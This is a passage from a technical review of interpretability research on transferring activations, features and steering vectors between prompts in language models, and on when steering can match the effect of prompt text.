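In other tasks, copying a single state works almost as well as changing the prompt. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, trained an embedding for one control token that told GPT-2 whether to add, subtract or copy. Without further training, they then inserted the corresponding state at that token in the first layer of a run that lacked the trained embedding.

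| Run | Correct operation chosen |
|---|---|
| Recipient, no edit (chance) | 33.3% |
| Recipient with inserted state | 79.9% |
| Donor with trained embedding | 82.4% |

The edit closed about 95% of the gap. In a version with only addition and subtraction, where chance is 50%, the inserted state reached 91.1% and the donor 94.2%, so the edit closed about 93% of the gap between chance and the donor.

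Lu and colleagues compared the successful run, which scored 79.9%, with one that used a weaker patch and scored 54.1%. Giving the weaker run the successful run's keys and values raised its accuracy to exactly 79.9%, and the reverse exchange lowered the successful run's accuracy to exactly 54.1%. They call the three-way result exact transfer because of these matches; the term doesn't mean that 79.9 equals 82.4. If the exchange covers every layer in which other tokens attend to the control token, the architecture guarantees both matches, so the accuracy on new questions is more informative.

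The controls show how much the edit's location matters. Lu and colleagues chose the layer and position on one set of examples and tested them on another. Accuracy was highest at the first layer and fell steadily to chance by layer 23, and only edits at the control token worked well. This makes sense because in the first layer, other tokens have received almost no information from the control token, so changing its state there is close to changing the word itself. In deeper layers, the rest of the prompt already carries information from the old instruction.

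A similar experiment on Qwen gave a perfect score at the right token and 38.3% at the end of the prompt. In one follow-up, however, random keys and values with matched statistics reached 86.3%, so some of Qwen's success may come from disturbing the recipient rather than from the donor's particular values.

Deng and colleagues also succeeded when they knew exactly where the information belonged. They blanked the answer out of a passage, then overwrote the states at the blank with states from a run on the full passage. Unlike the substituted keys, these states supplied the missing fact without any training. In this test, accuracy was 20% with the blank and 74.2% with the full passage. They found the position by comparing the two versions of the passage and chose the layer by trying several, which someone without the full passage could not do.

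An edit at one position can affect tokens beyond the next one. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) tested a model that was about to write a number by inserting, at the last position, a state representing a different number with the same first digit. The experimenters then supplied that first digit and made no further edits. The probability of the other number's last digit reached 0.737, compared with 0.020 when the inserted displacement came from an unrelated number. The edit affected the second digit through the cache, so a short answer can depend on what one position stored.

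### What StateSwap transferred

*StateSwap* is a less straightforward case. The experiment exchanged the state of an added marker token between prompts asking for the correct options and prompts asking for the incorrect ones, across layers 11–20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 21–40 in GLM-4-9B. Each prompt kept its own instruction, question and options. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after the exchange, on a reasoning subset of the MMLU exam benchmark and on Chinese medical questions.

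| Model and questions | Asked for correct options | Asked for incorrect options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

The overlap between the sets of questions the model answered correctly under the two prompts also rose, by 1.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

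Swapping the states raised accuracy in both directions, although a transfer of behaviour should have lowered it in one. On the medical questions, Qwen did worse when asked for incorrect options. Inserting the state from that weaker run into the stronger one should have lowered accuracy from 77.1% towards 74.4%, but accuracy rose to 80.3%. The natural contrast was −2.8 points and the edit produced +3.1, so the fraction of the contrast reproduced is about −1.1. The swap evidently changed the answers, but it didn't make the recipient perform like the donor.

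The swap may have worked by combining two attempts at the same question. Pooling the votes from both kinds of unedited prompt gave Qwen 80.2% on the medical questions, about the same as the better swapped run. Pooling the votes from both kinds of swapped run gave 81.6%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 1,015.

The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Adding the marker without swapping its state changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in a separate test that scored only the answer letters. Replacing the state with zeros or a random marker state changed the responses much more than the swap did, with median similarities of 0.66 for zeros, 0.62 for random states and 0.88 for the swap, where 1 means unchanged. Swapping the last ordinary token of the prompt instead left the responses nearly unchanged, at 0.98. The replacement and last-token controls compared only wording, so they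 don't show whether a random state would also have raised accuracy. A donor prompt with the same instruction in different words would better test whether the gain depends on the change of framing.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Longer answers make transfer harder when the inserted state has to supply the behaviour by itself. Lu and colleagues had GPT-2 reproduce sequences of 2 to 10 items, and found that editing the control token alone was no longer enough, so they had to copy states across the prompt. With two items, the successful run got 85.5% of tokens right, and a weaker run given its keys and values got 72.7%. With ten items, the figures were 70.0% and 50.4%. Also copying the queries, which help determine where each token attends, raised the weaker run to 81.7% with two items and 65.0% with ten.

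But an inserted state can still affect a long answer when the recipient's prompt supplies the other information the model needs. In *StateSwap*, the models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and the inserted state still affected the result. The question, the options and an instruction were available in the cache throughout.

Prompt length seems to matter less. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors replaced a whole list of worked examples and kept around 80–90% of the accuracy on tasks with one-token answers. Xu's removed-text test used only the long persona descriptions, so it can't show whether "As Yoda" would have transferred better. None of these experiments varied prompt length while keeping the task and the answer the same.

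The best explanation of these results is that a stored displacement works better when one known position holds what the answer needs. A control token holds the choice of operation, and a blank in a passage is where the missing fact belongs. But a persona affects choices throughout an answer, and the model can retrieve it from many positions each time. Lu and colleagues' method recovered much less when they applied it unchanged to other tasks in Qwen. It closed 3% of the gap between recipient and donor on prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 10% on BeaverTails, a collection of safety questions. Those figures are close to Xu's 7%, although the measures differ.

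Xu's edit also happened only once, at the end of the prompt. Most steering methods add their vector at every token the model generates, so the 7% can't be used to estimate what the same persona effect could do as a steering vector.

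## Do prompts change answers through the directions used for steering?

Researchers often infer how a model works from steering it. They find a direction that tracks a concept, such as whether a name is familiar to the model, add a vector along that direction, and see the answers change. They then conclude that the model itself uses the direction, so that an unfamiliar name in a prompt changes the answer by moving the model's activations along it.

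This inference has a gap, because a model may respond to a push that no prompt would produce. To close it, a test must copy the value that a real prompt gives to that one direction and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Xu's test without the persona text can't do this, because it inserted a whole stored displacement.

### Steering outside the natural range

Che and Li ran such tests on two sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. Both features respond to the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it answered them all incorrectly. Given one known and one unknown entity, the "known" feature ranked them correctly about 87% of the time and the "unknown" feature about 75%.

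Steering with the "unknown" feature also worked well, raising the abstention rate from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Che and Li added the feature's direction at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. Abstention here means any response without a real answer, such as "I don't know" or a statement that the film doesn't exist.

But the added vector was about twice as long as the state it was added to. On unedited questions, the feature's score ranged from −8 to 31.7, with a median of 4.8, but steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li therefore took 400 new questions and set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name.

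| Score of the "unknown" feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, within the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the score that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The value within the natural range added only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The test was generous because that value raised the median score by more than 10, while matched known and unknown entities differ by only 4.6 on average.

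The high value added 12 points, far fewer than the 46 from the original steering, even though the feature reached the same score. The original steering edited more tokens, which probably explains most of the difference. The fair comparison for the effect of leaving the natural range by itself is therefore 12 points against 1.5, because using 46 would exaggerate that effect.

Edits within the natural range can change behaviour. Che and Li also tested a direction that separates instructions to refuse from instructions to answer. When they set the projection onto this direction to its average under instructions to refuse, refusals rose by 29 points on 100 prompts. The weak result for the "unknown" feature is therefore not due to the test being unable to detect any effect.

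They also tested the "known" feature with pairs of names for the same thing. Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole state at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The state at the name therefore carried nearly all of the advantage, with no detectable contribution from the feature across 500 pairs.

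### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests use matched pairs of inputs. In each pair, $c_1$ tends to show the behaviour, such as a question about an unknown entity, and $c_0$ tends to show it less. The feature's natural values on these inputs are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$, and $B_{ij}$ is the average behaviour on the inputs $c_i$ when the feature has the value $Z_j$. The natural contrast is $B_{11} - B_{00}$.

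Installation puts $Z_1$ into the run on $c_0$, and removal puts $Z_0$ into the run on $c_1$. The scores are the fractions of the contrast that each edit produces or eliminates:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{B_{11} - B_{00}}.$$

Rescue begins with a different edit, $U$, at an earlier layer, which weakens the behaviour on $c_1$. With $U$ still in place, the experimenter restores the feature to $Z_1$ at its own layer and measures how much of the behaviour comes back:

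$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_{U+R} - B_U}{B_{11} - B_U},$$

where $B_U$ is the average behaviour after the early edit alone and $B_{U+R}$ the average after the restoration.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li used a difference of means instead of a published feature. They subtracted the average state at the end of known names from the average at the end of unknown ones. Over 400 matched pairs, the model abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. The installation and removal scores are fractions of this contrast. Installing the direction raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered abstentions on unknown entities only from 299 to 287, a score of 12/179, or 0.07. In the rescue test, an edit at layer 12 lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction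 at layer 15 brought them back to 262. This recovered 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, a score of 0.26.

| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Difference of means, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Subject–verb agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

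The published features transferred little in either direction, but the estimates are rough. With 148 pairs, the interval for installing the "unknown" feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the true figure could be zero or as high as about a third.

The two difference-of-means directions are harder to interpret. Judging by the answers, the Llama direction is enough to cause abstention, but the model hardly depends on it. The reverse is true of the Gemma direction. This doesn't show that the Llama direction accounts for 89% of an unfamiliar name's effect inside the model.

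To see why, suppose a model abstains whenever some margin is above zero, and an unfamiliar name raises that margin by 6, with 2 of the 6 coming through the direction.

| | Known name | Unknown name | Known name after installation | Unknown name after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Model 2 | −5 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

In model 1, installing the direction flips the answer and removing it doesn't, so the scores are 1 and 0. In model 2 they are 0 and 1. Yet the direction supplies a third of the change in margin in both models, so scoring the margin itself would have given one third for both installation and removal. Che and Li counted abstentions for the entity questions and did not measure a margin, so their results are consistent with both this explanation and a real difference in the two models' internal mechanisms.

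The agreement features avoid the problem because Che and Li scored them by a margin, the difference between the logits for "is" and "are". Pythia-70M, a very small model, should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Switching between singular and plural nouns changed the logit difference by 7.3, and a set of 147 features reproduced or eliminated about 95% of that change on nouns not used to choose the features. Random sets of features, matched for number and frequency of activation, moved the difference by at most 0.65.

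This is the clearest positive case in the study, but it is an easier one than steering with a single direction at one middle layer, where the effect has to pass through all the later layers. The set covers six places in the residual stream, and the last is the output of the model's final layer, where an edit changes the logits directly.

The result also depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the state. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes feature values from a state, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. The scores above come from moving the state along the decoder directions. Because the features overlap, the encoder then returns values slightly different from the ones requested. So Che and Li also searched for a change to the state that made the encoder return almost exactly the requested values. This made the transfer worse, with installation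 falling from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the state as input, not the encoder's output, so a more accurate feature value need not mean a more natural state. Both methods produced the right verb on about 99% of pairs, so counting verbs alone would have hidden the difference.

### Copying one neuron between prompts

Huang and Liu asked the same question about a single neuron, the one whose edit turned 17 into 15. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 40 in new wordings, setting this neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. Editing neurons chosen in two related models raised the share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%.

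Huang and Liu next tested a change caused by the prompt. An ordinary request for a number and a request to choose every number with equal probability produce very different distributions, and turning one into the other would require moving 65–71% of the probability. Huang and Liu copied the neuron's value from one kind of prompt into the other and measured how far the answers moved towards the distribution of the prompt it came from, where 1 would be a complete match. The pooled scores were 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three models.

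Although the average effects were small, some swaps had larger ones. The median swap moved between 1% and 2% of the probability, but 7–13% of swaps moved more than 10%, some towards the donor and some away from it. In Qwen3-4B, the effect on one logit-based measure averaged 0.056 when Huang and Liu ignored its sign and −0.012 when they kept it. The neuron therefore affected the answer on some prompts, but not consistently in the direction expected from the change of instruction.

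In a separate comparison, Huang and Liu swapped either the neuron's value or the whole state at the same layer, using ten pairs of prompts in which one asked for a number and the other for a random number. Swapping the whole state scored 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while swapping the neuron's value scored −0.06 and −0.04. The whole state at that layer and position therefore carried a good part of the instruction's effect, so the choice of layer and position doesn't explain the neuron's low scores.

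Huang and Liu found an even wider gap between how much the neuron's activation changed and how much it affected the answer when they studied the effect of earlier answers. Having already given one number changes which number a model gives next. In Qwen3-4B, the earlier number changed the neuron's activation by 4.9, more than twice the change of 1.8 that had turned 17 into 15. But copying the activation gave pooled progress of only 0.0007, and 0.0014 in Qwen3-8B. They estimate that the neuron's effect at that point was only about 1% of the earlier number's effect.

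Replacing the cached keys and values of the earlier number at all layers did transfer the effect, giving 0.753 and 0.903. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.0007 because they come from a narrower measure: Huang and Liu fixed the next number's first digit and scored only what followed. But they do show that the model could retrieve the information from the earlier tokens without relying on this neuron when making the choice.

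### Splitting a displacement along the steering direction

A single neuron or feature is a narrow target. The steering vectors that people use are mostly differences of means, and the tool-calling experiments of Wu and colleagues show how much of a natural displacement lies along one. If $\delta$ is the displacement between the states for two requests that call for different tools, and $v$ is the steering vector for those tools, the displacement splits into

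$$\delta_{\parallel} = \frac{v^\top \delta}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v, \qquad \delta_{\perp} = \delta - \delta_{\parallel}.$$

The part $\delta_\parallel$ lies along the steering direction and $\delta_\perp$ is the remainder, which Wu and colleagues also added by itself. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the tools each edit closed at some layers of Gemma 3 4B, numbered from 0 to 33:

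| Layer | Whole displacement | Part along the steering direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −2% | −2% | 1% |
| 16 | 31% | 11% | 15% |
| 20 | 76% | 35% | 20% |
| 26 | 90% | 59% | 30% |
| 33 | 100% | 48% | 48% |

At layer 13, even the whole displacement has no effect, so there is no effect to divide between its two parts. Wu and colleagues therefore summarised only the 29 of 40 tested layers where the whole displacement closed at least a fifth of the gap. All 29 are close to the middle of the network or later. In these layers, the part of the displacement along the steering direction had 30–84% of the whole displacement's effect, and the remainder had 17–49%.

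Wu and colleagues chose the layers by an outcome on the same pairs of requests, so the ranges describe layers where copying the state already works, not typical layers. The endpoints of the two ranges also can't be paired with each other. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the parts separately close 35% and 20% of the gap, a total 21 points lower than what they close together.

Even so, this is much better evidence for the steering direction than anything in the neuron experiments. The part of the displacement along that direction made up 46–86% of its length, while a random direction in a space this large would account for only 1% or 2%. A random vector as long as the steering part never changed the gap by more than 9%. Per unit of length, the steering part had more effect than the remainder at all 29 layers, though at two of them the advantage was under 10%. So when a new request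 calls for a different tool, the state moves along the direction that researchers steer with, and this movement helps to change the tool. The remainder also contributes, and at layers 16 and 18 of Gemma 3 4B its total effect was slightly larger than the steering part's.

These were all installation tests. Wu and colleagues did not remove the steering component from the run on the second request to see whether the model went back to the first tool.

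Wu and colleagues tested whether the steering vectors simply raise the logit of the target tool's name. Each token has a row in the unembedding matrix, and moving a state along that row raises the token's logit. They removed the parts of the steering vectors that lay along the rows for the tools' names, rescaled the remainder to the original length, and steered again. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs of tools still switched. At one middle layer in each of three models, 92–100% of the original switches remained. Steering at the last layer therefore works mostly by changing the logits directly, while steering at a middle layer affects an earlier step in the choice.

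### Does effective steering recreate the donor's state?

A steering vector could also work by putting the model into roughly the state that a suitable prompt would have produced. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors on prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers. If so, inserting the model's state from the prompt with unscrambled answers should work, and so should adding the function vector when it is only as long as the distance between the model's states on the two prompts.

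| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| True state at the chosen layer and every later one (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| True state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, as long as the natural displacement | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Neither prediction held. At their working strengths, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural displacement in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they did not reproduce the state that the intact prompt produces at that layer.

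I would put less weight on the failure of the true state. Shih and colleagues edited the fairly early layers 7 and 8 and left the scrambled examples in the prompt. If the final token had not yet gathered much from the examples at that depth, its state would contain little to transfer, and later layers would still attend to the scrambled examples. The natural displacement at that site was indeed small. The result is good evidence that these function vectors work by some other means, but weaker evidence that a model never has a compact state for the task. Hendel and colleagues found that a patched state did preserve most of the accuracy in a recipient with no competing examples.

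In a follow-up test, Shih and colleagues checked whether the large vector quickly puts the model into a state that then sustains itself. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared when they subtracted the vector soon after adding it, and survived only when they waited until late in the network. So the vector had to stay in the residual stream through much of the network.

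They also built a case in which an edit does change a state that the model uses. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they edited the model's internal state to represent the opposite value but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move correctly to the edited value, as shown by the next bit it wrote, 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With the same kind of edit in random directions, this happened about 2% of the time.

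This is convincing because the same edit, followed by a different move, led the model to write a different bit, the one the task's rules required. A vector that merely favoured one answer would have favoured the same bit whatever the move.

Ordinary steering had similar success, with a function vector made for the same task producing the intended next state on 64% of new examples. But only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that encoded the bit. Two edits can therefore succeed at similar rates while changing the model's internal state in largely different directions, and a researcher could not tell this from the answers alone.

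### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a small enough push, the change in the logits is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $o$ is the vector of logits and $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each number in the state. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$, adding it to the state does nothing to the logits, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer equally well. Since any multiple of $v_0$ would do, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and no amount of steering can reveal which of them the model "really" uses.

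In the two-number model from earlier, the margin was $m = u^\top h$ with $u = (0.5, -1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ raises the margin by 0.5. Adding $(-1, -1)$ also raises it by 0.5, although the two vectors point more than 90 degrees apart. They differ by $(2, 1)$, which has no effect on the margin.

The toy example also shows that copying natural values can distinguish two vectors that steer equally well. The prompt's displacement was $(1, -1)$, and the part of it along $(1, 0)$ had a third of the full effect. The displacement is perpendicular to $(-1, -1)$, so the donor and the recipient have the same value along that vector, and copying it transfers nothing. The prompt therefore acts partly through $(1, 0)$ and not at all through $(-1, -1)$.

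It is less clear how far the argument applies to real models. The proof treats $J$ as the same for every prompt, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may well affect another. It also isn't obvious that $J$ maps any nonzero vector exactly to zero, since a model has far more logits than numbers in its state. In support, Venkatesh and Kurapath note that in Llama 3.1 8B, the states from 200 prompts vary mainly in 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But they acknowledge they haven't shown that the directions in which states vary little are the ones the later layers ignore.

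Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama and in Qwen2.5 3B. Classifier scores for the text with and without the extra vector differed by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. But the extra vector always had a length of 1, regardless of the steering vector's length, so in some cases it may have changed the steering vector only slightly. And in a test that included new kinds of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to make the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noise would shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

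Their measurements of the logits fit the theory poorly. A vector in a blind spot would not move the logits, but adding the perpendicular vector, at the same length as the steering vector, moved Qwen's logits 85–105% as much as steering did, and Llama's 54–84% as much.

They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further, by a factor of about 1.4 in Qwen. This is the ratio one would expect if the logits were equally sensitive in every direction, because the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times their length.

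The experiments support a weaker claim, that many different vectors produce about the same average amount of a trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that vectors from seven types of prompt had similar average effects but quite different directions. The weaker claim is enough to undermine the inference that if steering along a direction works, the model uses that direction itself. The answers could still differ between vectors, and the movement in the logits suggests that they often would.

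### Backup components

A low removal score also doesn't prove that the model ignores a direction, because something else in the model may compensate when the direction is removed. Che and Li make this point about their own results, citing McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024), who disabled attention layers or heads and found that later parts of the network made up for them. If Llama does this, the removal score of 0.07 understates what the direction normally contributes.

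Backups can exist without any such reaction. If two components always carry the same information, removing either one changes little, but restoring either one may bring the behaviour back. If the model needs both, removing one does a lot of damage, but restoring only one helps little. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores, which is 0.26 for the Llama direction and 0.61 for the Gemma direction. Even the larger score can be too low, because a model can use a direction that scores low on both tests. Kim and Choi found this kind of redundancy for traits in a system prompt, where blocking any single route to the answer made almost no difference.

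Wu and colleagues found that the last-layer MLP usually narrows the leading tool's lead, doing so in 27 of 32 unedited runs in Gemma 3 4B and 30 of 32 in Qwen 3 4B. This would reduce the effect of many edits, because an edit that weakens the leading tool would presumably also weaken the MLP's effect against it.

Huang and Liu found that later layers can shrink or enlarge an effect. For requests between 21 and 40, their neuron's direct effect on the choice of first digit was about 0.07 on their scale, but only 0.02 remained after the later layers. In the 17-to-15 case, they compared two edits to the attention output at layer 33, replacing either a single head's output or the output of all the other heads. Each edit directly contributed about 0.02 to the margin between 7 and 5. By the end of the network, the effect of the single-head edit had grown to 0.153 and that of the other edit to 0.034.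 Holding the MLP outputs of the last two layers fixed reduced both to about 0.03. A transfer score therefore measures a feature's effect together with how the rest of the model changes after the edit, and low installation scores may be too low for the same reason as low removal scores.

One way to look for backups is to remove a direction in more places, as Che and Li did with the refusal direction. When they set the direction at one layer and one token to its value under instructions to answer, refusals fell by 6 points, although setting it to its refusal value at the same place had raised them by 29. Erasing the direction at every layer and token lowered refusals by 45 points, so the weak result at one token did not mean that the direction was unimportant. But the broader edit is a much less precise test, because it sets the direction to zero on every token instead of to a value from a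 matched prompt, and it may disturb other things that the model uses the direction for.

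## When can adding a vector match the effect of adding words?

A prompt adds tokens for later tokens to attend to, while a steering vector changes the states of existing tokens. Zhu and Zhu prove that, inside a single attention head, changing one token's state can have exactly the same effect as adding a word. They hold most of the model fixed in their proof, which also shows why an exact match for one token of the answer may not hold for the next.

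### One altered token instead of two

Let $a_j = \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ be the unnormalized attention weight of token $j$. A head's output is $\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$.

Suppose a prompt token $p$ follows the last input token $t$. It adds $a_p v_p$ to the numerator and $a_p$ to the denominator. Steering leaves $p$ out and adds a displacement $r$ to the state of $t$. This changes the key of $t$ by $W_K r$ and its value by $W_V r$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that turn states into keys and values. The output stays the same if the altered token contributes as much to both sums as $t$ and $p$ did together:

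$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

A single vector $r$ has to satisfy both equations. By the theorem, some $r$ does so and makes the two outputs identical whenever there is a direction $z$ that leaves the value unchanged but changes how well the key matches the query, that is, when $W_V z = 0$ and $q^\top W_K z \neq 0$. Adding enough of $z$ to an $r$ that gives the right value makes the weight right too. This condition is mild. A value typically has about a hundred numbers and a state has thousands, so many directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to change how well the key matches the query.

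The fixed-state assumption is much more restrictive. The theorem compares the two outputs for the same query and assumes that every other token's state is the same in both cases. In a real model, an added word changes the states of the tokens after it from the first layer onwards, so by a middle layer their queries, keys and values differ. The theorem also leaves out positional encoding and the rescaling step.

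In a small numerical example, each state has three numbers. The first two are the key and the third is the value. The query is $(1, 0)$, and the example omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Token | Key | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier token | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Last input token | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Added prompt token | (0.69, 0) | 8 | 2 |

Without the prompt token, the output is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$. With it, the output is $(0 + 2 + 16)/4 = 4.5$. The output is also 4.5 without the prompt token if the last input token has a weight of $1 + 2 = 3$ and a value of $18/3 = 6$. A key of $(1.10, 0)$ gives this weight, since $e^{1.10} \approx 3$. Adding $r = (1.10, 0, 4)$ to the last input token's state gives $(0 + 3 \times 6)/(1 + 3) = 4.5$.

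### Why the match fails for other queries

Every later token has its own query. Here are the outputs in the same example when the query changes but $r$ does not:

| Query | With the added token | With the altered token |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| (1, 1.10) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (0, 0) | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| (2, 0) | 5.67 | 5.40 |
| (3, 0) | 6.60 | 5.79 |

The query $(1, 1.10)$ attends more to the earlier token, which lowers both outputs equally. If the query's first number changes, the outputs no longer match, because attention then divides differently between the last input token and the prompt token. The altered token's value is fixed, and it is the right average only for the original division.

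In general, the match still holds after the query changes if the change is perpendicular to two directions: the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, and the key change $W_K r$. With 128-dimensional keys, this leaves at least 126 independent directions in which the query can change without breaking the match, but an ordinary change will usually have some component along the other two.

Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times the distance from the nearest query that preserves the match. The error also can't exceed the largest distance between any two of the original values. The bound can be loose. In the example, it allows an error of about 5 at a distance of one unit, but the actual errors are 0.33 and 0.27.

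Longer prompts make the match harder to preserve because each added token brings another key, and how strongly the query matches that key must also stay in proportion. A 50-token prompt can take up as many as 51 of the 128 directions. Steering more tokens has a similar effect because their keys also differ from one another, so applying the vector in more places doesn't make the match more robust.

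Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions in OLMo 3 7B on 100 examples, using the model's real attention, including positional encoding and rescaling. They fitted a vector that approximately reproduced the effect of four prompt tokens at one query. The error was very small at that query and grew as they moved the query in the directions that matter. Errors also tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

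A whole layer is harder to match than one head because every head reads the same altered state. Zhu and Zhu give a two-head example in which each head can be matched separately, but no single $r$ matches both. An exact match for every head isn't always necessary, since errors in different heads can cancel when the layer adds up their outputs. The theorem covers one layer with its inputs held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering can match a prompt through the whole model. The method in *Memory Inception* (2026) doesn't need a match because it adds keys and values, computed from text, for the model to attend to.

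### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt comes before the answer and does not change as the model writes, so Zhu and Zhu also tested whether steering could stop early. They steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and compared the results with steering throughout the answer. They used ordinary differences of means rather than the theorem's displacements, which depend on the particular prompt and query. In OLMo 3 7B, these differences pointed partly in the same direction as a displacement fitted to all the heads at once. The theorem therefore motivates these experiments more than it explains their results.

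Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks. In three, the model had to refuse harmful requests, write with positive sentiment or be polite, and they measured its general ability by its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. In the other two, it had to solve a mathematics problem and give the final answer either in a box or in plain text, and they measured its ability by its accuracy on those problems. They ran every test with simple addition and again with COAST, which turns a state towards the steering direction without changing its length.

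Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and preserved more of the model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix improved safety modestly but reduced ability by more. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but also reduced ability somewhat. Full steering and methods that let the strength fade or adapt during the answer achieved the strongest control in some settings, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

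The size of this advantage is uncertain because Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for addition, each ten times the last. Full steering could well work best at a strength between two of them.

A stronger push at one token can partly replace weaker pushes at many. If full steering adds $\lambda r$ at several tokens, then steering token $j$ alone requires a strength of about

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i a_i}{a_j},$$

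where the sum runs over all the tokens that full steering edits. If two tokens get a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength. The formula ignores the way the push itself changes the attention weights. Even so, when Zhu and Zhu compared single-token steering with steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error in the attention output of all those they tested. They still chose strengths for the behavioural tests by trial, because a close match to full steering might reproduce its side effects as well.

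Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the steering layer and strength came from a search over 36 combinations on 50 tuning examples, whereas each prompt was one fixed instruction, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." A better-worded prompt might have narrowed the gap on safety.

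The two formatting tasks are especially relevant to prompt transfer, because Zhu and Zhu made those vectors by averaging the difference in activations between the same problems with and without the formatting instruction. Each vector is therefore an average prompt-induced displacement. Rescaled and added at one token, it affected how the model wrote its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Xu's stored persona displacements, also added at one token, recovered little of the persona. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a final-answer format is a much narrower target than a persona, and Xu compared whole probability distributions and did not tune the strength.

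### How a brief push lasts

The effect of a brief edit can persist because the altered keys and values stay in the cache, or because the words already written influence the ones that follow. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Their experiments do not distinguish between these two causes.

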